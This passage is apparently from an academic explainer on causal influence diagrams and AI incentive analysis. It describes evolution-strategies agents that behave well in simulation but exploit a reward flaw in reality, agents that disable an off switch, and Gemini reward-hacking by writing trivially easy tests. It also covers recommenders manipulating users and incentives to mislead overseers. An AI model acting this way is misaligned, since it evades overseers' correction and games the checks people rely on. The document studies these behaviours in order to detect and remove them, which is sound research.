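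The owners can still use the real terminal, and if they do, the agent's next planning world will contain their new function. This is difficult to show in one diagram, because describing the terminal correctly requires an arrow from its future contents to future rewards, while describing the agent's plan requires leaving that arrow out.

### The same environment with different algorithms

In Friedl and colleagues' definition, the algorithm can be any map from an initial agent and a dataset to a trained agent. An experiment by Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, shows how much the choice of algorithm can matter. They study environments in which the action an agent's policy selects may not be the one that takes place, for instance because a supervisor overrides it. To the Markov decision process they add a function P_A(a | π, s), which gives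 the probability that action a takes place in state s if the agent has policy π. Because this function depends on the whole policy, a supervisor can respond to what the agent would do in other states.

In the main test, an agent first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, but gets the opposite of its choice 10% of the time. It can then complete the task properly, exploit a flaw in the reward function or abort.

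| | Complete | Exploit | Abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Reality | 2 | 3 | −3 |

If the agent reaches the real task, a supervisor first checks what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor makes the agent abort the real task.

Langlois and Everitt trained four algorithms 100 times each in this environment, and each algorithm reached the same policy in all of its runs. The last column gives the expected undiscounted reward per episode, derived from the rules.

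| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

Completing the task properly in both settings, and choosing reality, would earn 1.8.

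The first three algorithms estimate a value Q(s, a) for each action in each state. After every step, they move the estimate for the action that took place towards

R + γ × Q(next state, next action)

where R is the reward and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. They differ in which next action they use. Q-learning uses the one with the highest estimate, Virtual Sarsa uses one drawn from the agent's own policy, and Empirical Sarsa uses the one that actually takes place.

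When the supervisor intervenes, the executed action is "abort", so all three algorithms lower their estimate for aborting and not for exploiting. When exploiting is carried out in reality, it earns 3, so it still looks like the best action. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa also calculate values as if the agent will carry out its next action, so they overvalue the real task. Empirical Sarsa accounts for the coming intervention when valuing the real task, so it chooses the simulation, where nobody intervenes.

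Evolution strategies try out whole policies and favour those that earn the most reward, without estimating the value of individual actions. This led to a policy that behaves well in the simulation and exploits the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt suggest that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low rewards, because an overseer can easily see that something is wrong with the reward function.

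They also proved that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the policy that would be optimal if nobody modified the agent's actions. The proof assumes that the algorithms store a separate estimate for each pair of state and action, and that every action takes place infinitely often in every state, so it doesn't directly cover large neural networks. Empirical Sarsa may have no stable policy to converge to.

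Ignoring modifications is not always desirable. In one gridworld, a supervisor could stop the agent unless the agent disabled an off switch. In another, the agent could collect a small reward by drinking whisky, which made many of its moves random.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
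| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

The algorithms that left the off switch alone also failed to avoid the whisky, because both cases involve a change to the agent's actions and these algorithms do not take such changes into account.

A CID of the real environment would include the supervisor's interventions, but Langlois and Everitt show that Q-learning finds the best policy for a different diagram, in which every action the agent selects is carried out. To predict behaviour from a diagram, we therefore need to know which diagram the algorithm optimises for, and this may not be the diagram of the real environment.

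### What does the utility node stand for?

The utility node is similarly ambiguous. When developers use the diagram to design training, the node represents the score they give the agent. When somebody uses the diagram to predict what a trained system will do, the node represents what that system pursues, which may differ from the score.

Everitt and colleagues note that a system with a frozen policy no longer receives any reward, and call its utility "a kind of fiction". They still use this utility because they expect the system to keep acting as if it were optimising its training reward. A blog post, *Two notions of a goal* (2025), points out that humans, unlike such systems, keep learning from feedback while they act.

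*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that we should not expect trained systems to pursue reward. A reward optimiser, in Turner's sense, reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. Suppose the weather reporter finds a key that records a score of 1 even if it gives no answer. A reward optimiser would press the key, but a reporter that cared only about matching the sensor would not.

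Turner's argument starts from what reward does during training. In REINFORCE, a simple algorithm of the kind Turner has in mind, the reward determines how much to strengthen the action that came before it. Suppose the weather reporter answers "sun" after a reading of "sun" with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ), where θ starts at 0. If it answers "sun" and scores 1, the algorithm changes θ by

learning rate × reward × (1 − probability of the answer) = 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5

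The probability of answering "sun" after that reading rises from 0.5 to 0.622. If the score had been 0, θ would have stayed the same. The reporter receives only M as input, and its policy does not need to represent the score.

A more sophisticated agent could represent its reward, but Turner thinks it would usually learn to care about other things first. Suppose a person rewards a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is probably processing information about rubbish and bins as it does this, so training strengthens the computations that recognise and pick up rubbish. If the robot later works out that the button produces reward, it will never have acted for the sake of reward, so it will have no particular reason to press the button. It may even have a reason not to, if further training would make it stop caring about rubbish.

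One objection is that training selects for agents that get high reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours reaching red objects as much as getting reward. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce humans who mainly pursue it.

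Theorems also show that some algorithms converge to a policy that maximises reward. Turner points out that these theorems assume the agent tries everything, including actions that would destroy it or make it addicted to its own reward, and that a real agent would not explore this way.

Langlois and Everitt's results support part of Turner's case, since Q-learning settled on a policy that earned a reward of −2.6 when 2.7 was possible. Evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward, but this only shows how well the policy did in training. We would need to test it in a new situation to learn whether it was pursuing reward or something that had accompanied reward.

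Some critics replied that the argument confuses what the algorithm searches for with the goal of the resulting policy. A researcher who says that reinforcement learning maximises reward may be describing only the first. This objection makes Turner's conclusion less surprising, but it also supports distinguishing the two meanings of the utility node.

Critics also pointed to systems designed to maximise reward. Programs like AlphaGo search for the moves with the best predicted outcome, and Holtman's agents choose actions by maximising R in a planning world. For such an agent, the utility node in the planning diagram does represent what it pursues. Turner agrees that some agents of this kind are possible in theory, and in 2023 he added a note that the essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly and do not plan with a model of the environment.

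Language models raise a further problem for the argument, because they are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. If a model sometimes reasons about how to get reward, reinforcement learning could strengthen that reasoning from the start. Turner had not analysed this case in 2022, but has since accepted the point and now thinks reward optimisation is more likely, though still not what ordinary training would produce by itself.

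Evidence from behaviour is often ambiguous. A coding model that hard-codes the outputs its tests expect may be pursuing reward or just trying to pass the tests. To tell which, we would have to offer it reward without a pass, or the reverse.

Friedl and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by using two utility functions. U is the training objective, and Ũ is a goal the agent may have acquired instead. If the two have the same optimal policies in every training distribution, an agent pursuing either one can perform optimally in training.

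## Which incentives can be read off the graph?

A diagram can rule out some incentives before anyone fills in the probabilities. In the weather reporter's diagram, no arrows lead from the answer to the weather, so the reporter cannot raise its score by changing the weather. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues analyse four incentive concepts and prove a graphical test for each.

| Concept | Question about a variable X |
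|---|---|
| Value of information | Would the agent do better if it could observe X before deciding? |
| Response incentive | Does the decision depend causally on X under every optimal policy? |
| Value of control | Would the agent do better if it could also set X? |
| Instrumental control incentive | Does the decision affect the score by way of X? |

All four incentives concern policies that are optimal for the utility node in the diagram. If a trained system has learned some other goal, the modeller must put that goal in the utility node before reading the system's incentives off the graph.

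Everitt and colleagues apply the tests to two imaginary systems. In one, a university predicts applicants' grades and scores the predictions for accuracy. The arrows run Race → High school → Education → Grade → Accuracy, and another arrow runs from the predicted grade to Accuracy. The predictor sees each applicant's high school and gender, and gender affects nothing else in the diagram.

The other system recommends posts, and its utility is the user's clicks. It chooses the posts using a model of the user's original opinions. The posts and the original opinions affect the user's later opinions, and the posts and the later opinions affect the clicks.

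### d-separation and the minimal reduction

An observation can help only if it carries information about the score that the agent does not already have. To check this on a graph, we look at the paths between the observation and the score, following arrows in either direction. Whether information can pass through a variable in the middle of a path depends on which way the path's arrows point at that variable and on whether we know its value.

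| Pattern | Example | Middle variable unknown | Middle variable known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, A → B → C | Weather → reading → answer | Open | Blocked |
| Fork, A ← B → C | One sensor ← weather → another sensor | Open | Blocked |
| Collider, A → B ← C | Weather → score ← answer | Blocked | Open |

The collider is the least intuitive structure. If the reporter tosses a coin to choose its answer, we learn nothing about the weather from the answer. But if we also know that the reporter scored 1, we can work out the weather from its answer. Knowing a descendant of a collider also opens the path.

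A set of variables Z d-separates X from Y if knowing Z blocks every path between X and Y. X and Y are then independent given Z, whatever the probabilities on the graph. If Z does not d-separate them, at least one choice of probabilities makes them dependent given Z.

An observation X is nonrequisite if the decision D and the other observations d-separate it from the utilities that D can affect:

X ⊥ U_D | (Pa_D ∪ {D}) \ {X}

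Here Pa_D is the set of observations and U_D is the set of utility nodes downstream of D. Gender is nonrequisite in the grade predictor. Knowing the predicted grade blocks the chain from gender through the predicted grade to accuracy. It also opens the collider Gender → Predicted grade ← High school, but that path must continue through high school, which is known and blocks it. High school is requisite because its path to accuracy through education and the actual grade is open.

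The minimal reduction is the graph we get by deleting the arrows from all nonrequisite observations into the decision. Everitt and colleagues prove that at least one optimal policy uses only the observations whose arrows remain. For the grade predictor, the reduction deletes the arrow from gender. The graphs for the recommender and the weather reporter stay the same.

### Value of information

The value of information of X is the difference between the best expected utility with and without an arrow from X to the decision:

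VoI(X) = V*(with X → D) − V*(without X → D)

V* stands for the expected utility of an optimal policy. For the weather reporter, V* is 0.9 with the sensor reading and 0.6 without it, so the reading is worth 0.3. If the reporter could also see the weather, it would always be right and V* would be 1, so seeing the weather is worth another 0.1.

These values change with the environment.

| Environment | Value of the reading | Value of also seeing the weather |
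|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 |
| Chance of sun 0.05 | 0.95 − 0.95 = 0 | 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 |
| Sensor jammed at 0 | 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 |

If the chance of sun is p and the sensor is right with probability a ≥ 0.5 in either weather, the value of the reading is a − max(p, 1 − p), or zero if that is negative. The reading is therefore useful only if the sensor is more accurate than always guessing the more common weather.

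The graphical test for value of information is to add an arrow from a variable X to the decision D and check whether X is then requisite. Value of information makes sense only for variables that D does not affect, because otherwise the new arrow would create a cycle. In the grade predictor, high school, education and the actual grade pass the test. Race fails it because it is related to grades only through high school, which the predictor already takes as input.

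### Response incentives

A variable can affect an optimal decision even if observing it would be worth nothing. X has a response incentive if, for every optimal policy, there is some intervention do(X = x) and some setting ε of the noise variables for which

Dₓ(ε) ≠ D(ε)

Dₓ is the decision that the agent makes after the intervention. The policy stays fixed, so the agent cannot prepare for the change. For example, if somebody secretly holds a lamp to the weather reporter's sensor, a reporter that repeats the reading will change its answer. Dₓ does not cover the case where the reporter knows about the lamp and could use a different policy.

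A graph allows a response incentive on X if and only if its minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to D, meaning a path that follows the arrows all the way. Race → High school → Predicted grade is such a path, so the grade predictor may have an incentive to respond to race, even though race has no value of information. The predictor has no incentive to respond to gender.

This matters for counterfactual fairness, which requires that changing an applicant's race would not change the prediction. Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy violates this requirement if and only if race has a response incentive. The university could remove the incentive by hiding the high school from the predictor. But race would then have value of information, so the predictor could gain from any other input that revealed race.

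For other variables, a response incentive is desirable. An AI system that developers want to be able to switch off should respond to a shutdown command.

### Value of control and instrumental control incentives

The value of control of X is how much more utility the agent could get if it could choose the mechanism for X as well as its own policy. It is positive if

max over π of E_π[U] < max over π and g of E_π[U; g]

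where g is a new mechanism for X with the same parents. The weather reporter would gain 0.1 from controlling its sensor, because it could make the sensor perfect. In the country where the chance of sun is 0.05, the reading is worth nothing, but controlling the sensor is still worth 0.05. The graphical test is whether the minimal reduction has a directed path from X to a utility.

The drawback of this concept is that it includes things the agent has no power to change. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) point out that a chess program would always benefit from controlling whether its opponent resigns immediately. Value of information has a similar problem. A pilot whose altitude sensors are beyond repair would still benefit from knowing the altitude, but that benefit cannot shape what the pilot does.

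An instrumental control incentive also requires that the agent can influence X. To define it, suppose the agent makes its decision twice. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other affects it in every other way. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy π*, changing the first copy to some alternative d would change the expected utility:

E_π*[U with X as it would be under d | pa_D] ≠ E_π*[U | pa_D]

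Here pa_D is what the agent observes. The graphical test is whether a directed path from D to a utility passes through or ends at X. In the original weather reporter example, only the score meets this condition.

The reporter has an instrumental control incentive on the cover in the version where staff cover the sensor for three days if it answers "no sun". Let C be whether they cover the sensor, and suppose the reporter can see C on later days and then answers as well as it can. If today's reading is "no sun", the answer with the highest expected total score is "sun", at 2.843. If the answer stayed "sun" but C took the value it would have had after "no sun", the expected total would be 0.143 + 1.8 = 1.943. The incentive exists because these two totals differ.

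The next table gives the results of all four tests for the two systems. A dash means that the definition does not apply.

| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Grade predictor* | | | | |
| Race | No | Possible | Possible | No |
| Gender | No | No | No | No |
| High school | Possible | Possible | Possible | No |
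| Education | Possible | No | Possible | No |
| Actual grade | Possible | No | Possible | No |
| Accuracy | – | – | Possible | Possible |
| *Recommender* | | | | |
| Original opinions | Possible | Possible | Possible | No |
| Model of opinions | Possible | Possible | Possible | No |
| Later opinions | – | No | Possible | Possible |
| Clicks | – | – | Possible | Possible |

The possible incentive to influence users' later opinions is the worrying one. If emotional users' clicks are easier to predict, the recommender may get more clicks by showing posts that provoke strong emotions.

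### What a complete criterion guarantees

The table uses the word "possible" because the tests can rule out an incentive but can't confirm one. Each test is sound, meaning that if the graph fails it, no probabilities on that graph can produce the incentive. Each is also complete, meaning that if the graph passes, at least one set of probabilities on it produces the incentive, though the actual probabilities may not.

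The weather reporter's reading passes the test for value of information because the path M ← Y → U is open. The reading is worth 0.3 in the original environment and nothing when the chance of sun is 0.05, but the graph is the same in both cases. A complete test is therefore the best one that uses only the graph, and a better test would also need numbers such as the chance of sun.

To prove completeness, Everitt and colleagues construct a model with the incentive for every graph that meets the criterion. For an instrumental control incentive, they take a path from D through X to U and let D be 0 or 1. Each variable on the path copies the one before it, and everything else is 0. The only optimal decision is then D = 1, which gives a utility of 1. If X took the value it would have under D = 0, the utility would be 0.

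The proof for value of information is harder, because an observation can carry information about the score without being useful. In the cloudy country, a "sun" reading makes sun more likely but does not change the best answer. Everitt and colleagues found that a 1999 attempt at a proof had shown only that the score depended on the observation.

Carey notes that nobody has established how often incentives arise in graphs that allow them, and suggests adapting a known result about d-separation. Variables that are not d-separated are dependent under almost all choices of probabilities, and the only exceptions are where effects cancel exactly. But the weather reporter example rules out a similar result for value of information. A 90% accurate sensor is worthless whenever the chance of sun is below 10% or above 90%, which is a fifth of the possible values.

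### Why the arrows must be causal

Two diagrams can give the same probabilities for every choice an agent could make and still imply different incentives. In Carey's example, a decision D is 0 or 1 and a variable W copies it.

| | W affects the utility | W does not affect the utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms | W = D, U = W + D | W = D, U = 2D |
| Outcome of D = 0 | W = 0, U = 0 | W = 0, U = 0 |
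| Outcome of D = 1 | W = 1, U = 2 | W = 1, U = 2 |
| Utility if D = 1 but W is as under D = 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Instrumental control incentive on W | Yes | No |

To find out which model is true, we would have to change W without changing D, because watching the agent choose would not tell us, however many times we did it. The value of controlling W can also differ between the models. If W could also take the value 2, an agent that controlled it could raise its utility from 2 to 3 in the first model but would gain nothing in the second.

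Both models are causal in Heckerman and Shachter's weaker sense, because both correctly show what the decision affects. Incentives also depend on the arrows between other variables. For instance, if we drew the weather reporter's diagram with M → Y, there would be no directed path from the weather to the answer, so we would wrongly conclude that the reporter cannot have an incentive to respond to the weather. Value of information is an exception because it depends only on what the observations reveal about the score, so an ordinary influence diagram is enough.

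### Removing an incentive

Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the recommender's incentive to influence opinions by scoring it on the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions. The user's later opinions would then have no path to the score, but the recommender would still have an incentive to choose posts that the original user would like. This works only if the model predicts the original user's clicks without including the effects of earlier posts.

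Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn this idea into a general method. It is meant for parts of the environment that are easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for, such as a person's political beliefs. They call these parts delicate. A path-specific objective scores each action as if the delicate variables Z had the values they would have under some default action ā:

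score of action a = U(a, with Z as it would be under ā)

The agent no longer gets credit for changing Z. Suppose the developers of the weather reporter treat the cover as delicate and make "sun" the default answer. After a reading of "no sun", the objective still gives 2.843 for "sun" but gives 0.857 + 2.7 = 3.557 for "no sun", so the reporter answers "no sun". The staff then cover the sensor, and the real expected total is 2.657. The reporter no longer has an incentive to prevent this, but its answer still has the same effect on the cover.

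An agent with a path-specific objective can still respond to changes that it did not seek. In one small test, an agent can take a long path for a reward of 1 or a short path for a reward of 10, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. An agent whose objective treats the person's position as delicate takes the long path, but it takes the short path if the person ends up in the river for another reason.

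Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender. They treated users' preferences as delicate but let the system build loyalty by giving good recommendations. Population-based training, which copies the most successful recommenders, now scored each one using the preferences users would have had without its influence. The researchers tried three ways of estimating those preferences. The simplest kept them at their starting values, and another simulated how they would change if the recommendations were random.

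All three reduced the drift in preferences over 100 runs, with about the same accuracy as ordinary training and less than 15% more training time. Krueger and colleagues' remedy of moving learners between environments reduced drift at first but eventually increased it, because the recommenders became more accurate. Some drift occurred under every method, even with random recommendations, because users in the simulation become more interested in whatever they see. Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if the delicate variable is stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues could show that their simulated users were not stable, but they expect that proving real people are stable will be hard.

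Carey defines an impact incentive to cover side effects. An agent has an impact incentive on X if every optimal policy moves X more than some chosen distance from where a baseline policy would leave it. A graph allows an impact incentive if X and a utility are both descendants of the decision, even if X does not affect the utility. To prevent side effects, developers could penalise the agent for any change in X, but the agent would then have an instrumental control incentive on X, because it gains by keeping X near the baseline. That incentive could be useful if, for example, a recommender should protect its users from extremist content made by others. If the only worry is that the recommender itself will manipulate people, a path-specific objective is more suitable.

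Shortening the agent's horizon can also remove an incentive. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train a system to maximise only its reward for the current step, which includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. They use the instrumental control test to show that such a system has no incentive to control later states or rewards, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning creates one at every later step. An overseer who wanted honest weather reports would not approve of answering "sun" after a reading of "no sun", so this method would not teach the reporter to protect its sensor by giving that answer.

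In one experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but trivially easy, so its training reward was high but its code did badly on better tests. MONA avoided this and produced better code. The overseer's judgement must not depend on what the action led to, or the incentive returns. Farquhar and colleagues also note that MONA removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning creates. A model could still pursue such a strategy for other reasons, and the system still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action.

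### Testing language models for instrumental goals

The graphical tests concern agents with optimal policies. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a way to find out what a particular agent was trying to achieve. By their definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would have been just as good had it been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. If Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and the fire also destroys Alice's car, he intends to get the money but not to destroy the car. He would have had no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still have started it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

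The weather reporter that answers "sun" to protect its sensor intends to keep the sensor uncovered, because if the sensor were certain to stay uncovered, answering "no sun" would be worth 3.557, more than the 2.843 it expects from "sun". The full definition also covers agents with several reasons for acting, and requires the set of intended outcomes to be as small as possible so that side effects do not count.

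Intention has the same graphical test as an instrumental control incentive: the outcome must lie on a directed path from the decision to a utility. Carey adds a reverse version of the definition, in which the agent keeps its policy but loses its influence on the outcome. The reporter meets this definition too, because answering "sun" with a covered sensor is worth 1.943, less than the 2.657 it would expect from answering "no sun".

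Ward and colleagues test for intention by fixing an outcome and checking whether the agent changes its behaviour, which doesn't require knowing the agent's beliefs or utility. They prove that this test agrees with their original definition of intention if the agent responds optimally to every intervention and changes its policy only for a strict gain.

One illustration of the test uses GPT-4. When a user thought they were having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 had intended to get the user medical help.

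In another example, the researchers told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at the fruit and stopped once the user had said the word, but kept hinting if the user said "apple" instead. When told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it steered the user towards "monkey" first and then moved on. Getting the user to say "monkey" was therefore an instrumental goal.

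The test can also give the wrong answer. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. A naive application of the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, the extra sentence drew attention to the subject of the text. The test assumes that an intervention fixes the outcome and changes nothing else, which is hard to ensure when the intervention is a sentence in a prompt. These examples illustrate how to apply the test, but they come from a few conversations with an old model, which is too little evidence to judge the test's reliability.

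### Several decisions

When a diagram has more than one decision, an incentive at one decision can depend on what the agent does at the others. Carey's example is a lock with the combination 9, 9. The agent has an incentive to control the second digit if it sets the first to 9, but not if it sets the first to 8.

When an agent makes several decisions, an incentive at one of them might exist for all policies at the others, for all optimal policies, or only for some. Carey shows that the tests for response, instrumental control and impact incentives can still rule out all three cases. To apply a test to one decision, we treat the others as chance variables. If the graph fails the test, the incentive does not exist under any policy for the other decisions. If it passes, the incentive exists for some probabilities and some policy for the other decisions, but Carey does not prove that this policy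 can always be optimal.

In 2022, van Merwijk and colleagues proved that a test for value of information is complete for agents that forget only what they no longer need. The problem was still open in Carey's thesis for agents that forget more, though Carey proves that an observation can be valuable in some of these graphs. The other graphs are harder because an observation that looks necessary may be worth nothing if other decisions pass on the information, just as the weather reporter's first answer can reveal a reading it has forgotten.

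In a blog post, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain why the tests can also fail when there are several agents. More information can make an agent worse off if an opponent knows the agent has it and becomes more cautious. In an actor-critic system, the actor can behave as if it had an incentive to control its environment, because the critic learns from what happens there. The single-agent test finds no such incentive.

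### How useful are the criteria in practice?

The tests do not measure how strong an incentive is or show whether a response is the right one. The weather reporter repeats the reading of an ordinary sensor and contradicts the reading of an inverted one, so there is a response incentive in both cases. A system that did the opposite of every shutdown command would also be responding to the command. Carey concludes that researchers should start from particular safety problems and use incentive concepts where they help, instead of developing the concepts first and then looking for applications.

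Measuring an incentive's strength can require more than data. The definitions of response, instrumental control and impact incentives compare what happens with what would have happened on the same occasion. The graph correctly allows a response incentive on the weather whether the sensor sometimes misfires or sometimes sticks, but data on the weather and the readings cannot distinguish the two faults, so they cannot determine how strong the response is. Similarly, except for effects within a single time step, experiments alone cannot determine the score required for path-specific objectives, so developers must rely on a simulation or further assumptions.

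Fixed diagrams also represent changing causal relations poorly. Drawing every arrow that is ever active can create new paths, so the graph rules out fewer incentives. Carey suggests that a probability tree may be a better model when different choices lead to situations with different variables.

The most basic requirement for using these tests is knowing the graph. Everitt and colleagues argue that designers often know much of it because they choose what the system observes and how to calculate its score, which they can do before they know any probabilities. Carey agrees that the tests are most useful when experts know the causal structure but not the probabilities. With plenty of experimental data, it may be easier to measure a property such as fairness directly.

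This reply is convincing for the arrows into the decision and the score, but less so for the rest of the graph. The university chooses whether its predictor sees an applicant's gender, but not whether gender affects education. If gender does affect education, there is an open path from gender to accuracy, and the predictor may have an incentive to discriminate after all. Designers of a recommender have more control over the arrow that matters most to them. If they calculate its score from a frozen model of the user's original opinions, they know that later opinions cannot affect the score, even if the posts change those opinions.

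## Must an agent that copes with change have a causal model of its world?

Developers need to know the causal graph to use the incentive tests. Richens and Everitt prove that an agent that can adapt to a wide enough range of shifts must, in a sense, know the graph too. Pearl had argued that human-level AI would be impossible without causal reasoning. Yet many AI systems handle a variety of tasks although nobody built causal reasoning into them, perhaps by relying on heuristics. The theorems imply that heuristics that work under enough shifts must contain the same information as a causal model.

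### The three theorems

The theorems apply to diagrams with one decision, one utility and no common causes left out. The decision must be unmediated, meaning it affects the utility directly and not through other variables. The weather reporter's answer qualifies because it does not change the weather. The best policy must also depend on the environment.

The most demanding assumption is that the agent responds well to every mixture of local interventions on the environment variables, including shifts that hide some of its inputs. The agent is assumed to know which shift has occurred.

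Under these assumptions, Richens and Everitt prove three results.

1. If the agent's policy is optimal under every such shift, its policies determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for the ancestors of the utility, which are the variables with a directed path to it.
2. If the agent's regret is at most δ under every such shift, its policies determine an approximate causal model. For small δ, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to δ.
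3. Conversely, a causal model is enough to find the best policy under any soft intervention, and for any utility that depends on the variables in the model. Small errors in the model lead to proportionally small regret.

The first two results hold for "almost all" diagrams. They can fail for certain exact combinations of probabilities and scores, but values drawn at random from a smooth distribution would form such a combination with probability zero. The results fail, for example, if the score is D + Y and X changes how much Y varies but not its average. No shift in X would then change the best decision, so one could not infer anything about X from the agent's choices.

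In the weather reporter's diagram, the ancestors of the score include the weather and the sensor reading, which affects the score through the answer. If sunshine also faded the office curtains, a robust reporter would not need to know that, because the curtains affect neither its answer nor its score.

Together, the theorems imply that robustness at one task provides enough information for others. For example, the user who plans weddings loses 20 points whenever the reporter wrongly answers "sun". From the policies of a reporter that pursues only accuracy, we could recover the probabilities and calculate that this user should always hear "no sun", though the reporter would still pursue accuracy. Richens and Everitt suggest that this result could help explain how general abilities arise from narrow training.

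### Recovering the model from the agent's answers

The proof treats the agent as a policy oracle and derives the agent's causal model from its responses to carefully chosen shifts. Whoever chooses the shifts knows the variables and the scoring rule, but not the probabilities or the arrows between environment variables.

Suppose we hide the sensor from the weather reporter and tell it that somebody will set Y to 0 with probability q and otherwise leave the weather alone. The chance of sun is now 0.6(1 − q). The reporter should answer "sun" as long as this is above one half, so its answer changes when

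0.6(1 − q) = 0.5, which gives q = 1/6

We do not know P(Y=1), but we can raise q until the reporter's answer changes. If it changes at q = 1/6, then P(Y=1) × 5/6 = 0.5, so P(Y=1) = 0.6. Richens and Everitt's algorithm finds the switching point by trying random values of q between 0 and 1. The reporter would answer "sun" for about a sixth of them.

The same method works for any two decisions. Suppose d₁ is better than d₂ by an amount A under the shift we are studying, while d₂ is better than d₁ by an amount B under a second shift that fixes every variable. If the second shift occurs with probability q and the first one otherwise, the best decision changes when

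(1 − q) × A = q × B

The scoring rule alone determines B, so we can calculate A from q. For the reporter, B is 1 and q is 1/6, so A is 0.2, the difference between being right 60% and 40% of the time.

We find the arrows by repeating the procedure while fixing other variables. The reporter cannot see the sensor in the first two rows of the following table, and it sees a reading of "sun" in the last two.

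| What we tell the reporter | Its answer changes at | What this reveals |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor is fixed at 0, and somebody sets Y to 0 with probability q | q = 1/6 | With the sensor fixed at 0, the chance of sun is 0.6 |
| The sensor is fixed at 1, and somebody sets Y to 0 with probability q | q = 1/6 | With the sensor fixed at 1, the chance of sun is 0.6 |
| Somebody sets Y to 1, but with probability q sets Y to 0 and M to 1 instead | q = 9/19 | If there is sun, the sensor reads "sun" with probability 0.9 |
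| Somebody sets Y to 0, but with probability q sets both Y and M to 1 instead | q = 1/11 | If there is no sun, the sensor reads "sun" with probability 0.1 |

In the third row, a "sun" reading is genuine with probability 0.9(1 − q) and forced with probability q. The two probabilities are equal at q = 9/19, so the reporter changes its answer there.

Setting the weather affects the sensor's readings, so there is an arrow from Y to M. There is no arrow from M to Y, because setting the sensor's reading does not affect the chance of sun.

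For larger graphs, the proof works backwards from the score. It first recovers the mechanisms of variables that affect the score directly, then those of their parents, and so on. At each step, it fixes all variables that are not on the path to the score. If the variable under study has many values, a local intervention merges all but one of them, so that only one probability is unknown. One variable is a parent of another if changing the first, with all others fixed, changes the distribution of the second.

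Researchers looking for causal structure usually measure how many variables respond to an intervention. Here they need to observe only how the decision responds.

### Agents that make small mistakes

A slightly suboptimal reporter might not change its answer at exactly q = 1/6. With the sensor hidden, "sun" is better than "no sun" by 0.2 − 1.2q. A reporter with regret of at most δ can switch wherever this difference is between −δ and δ.

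| Maximum regret | Possible switching points | Resulting estimate of P(Y=1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.167 | 0.600 |
| 0.01 | 0.158 to 0.175 | 0.594 to 0.606 |
| 0.02 | 0.150 to 0.183 | 0.588 to 0.612 |
| 0.04 | 0.133 to 0.200 | 0.577 to 0.625 |

Doubling the regret roughly doubles the error, because the difference in expected utility is linear in q. Later steps of the proof add and multiply these estimates, and because the errors are small, the results also have errors proportional to δ.

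The agent's mistakes can also make fixing one variable appear to change another slightly when it has no effect. Richens and Everitt therefore include an arrow in the graph only if the error ranges do not overlap. The resulting graph contains no false arrows but can leave out arrows for weak effects.

*proof explained for robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the second theorem relies on three unstated assumptions. The agent must not randomise, its regret must be small after every observation and not just on average, and its switching points must be the optimal ones, slightly shifted. The first assumption matters even for the weather reporter. With the sensor hidden and q = 0, a wrong answer incurs a regret of 0.2, so a reporter with a regret of 0.02 could answer "no sun" 10% of the time and would then have no sharp switching point.

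Richens and Everitt tested the procedure on 1,000 random environments, each with a binary decision and two binary latent variables. As motivation, they describe a doctor deciding whether to give pain relief to patients with two diseases that nobody can observe directly. If treatments can cure either disease, changes in the doctor's choices would reveal how common the diseases are and whether one causes the other.

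In each environment, the researchers chose the joint distribution, the direction of the arrow and the scores at random. They simulated an agent that picked randomly between the two decisions whenever the worse one was within the regret bound. They expressed this bound as a fraction of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before the shift. With a bound of 30%, the procedure found the correct graph in about 90% of the environments, compared with 50% for guessing. Errors in the graph and the probabilities grew with the regret bound, but apparently less than proportionally.

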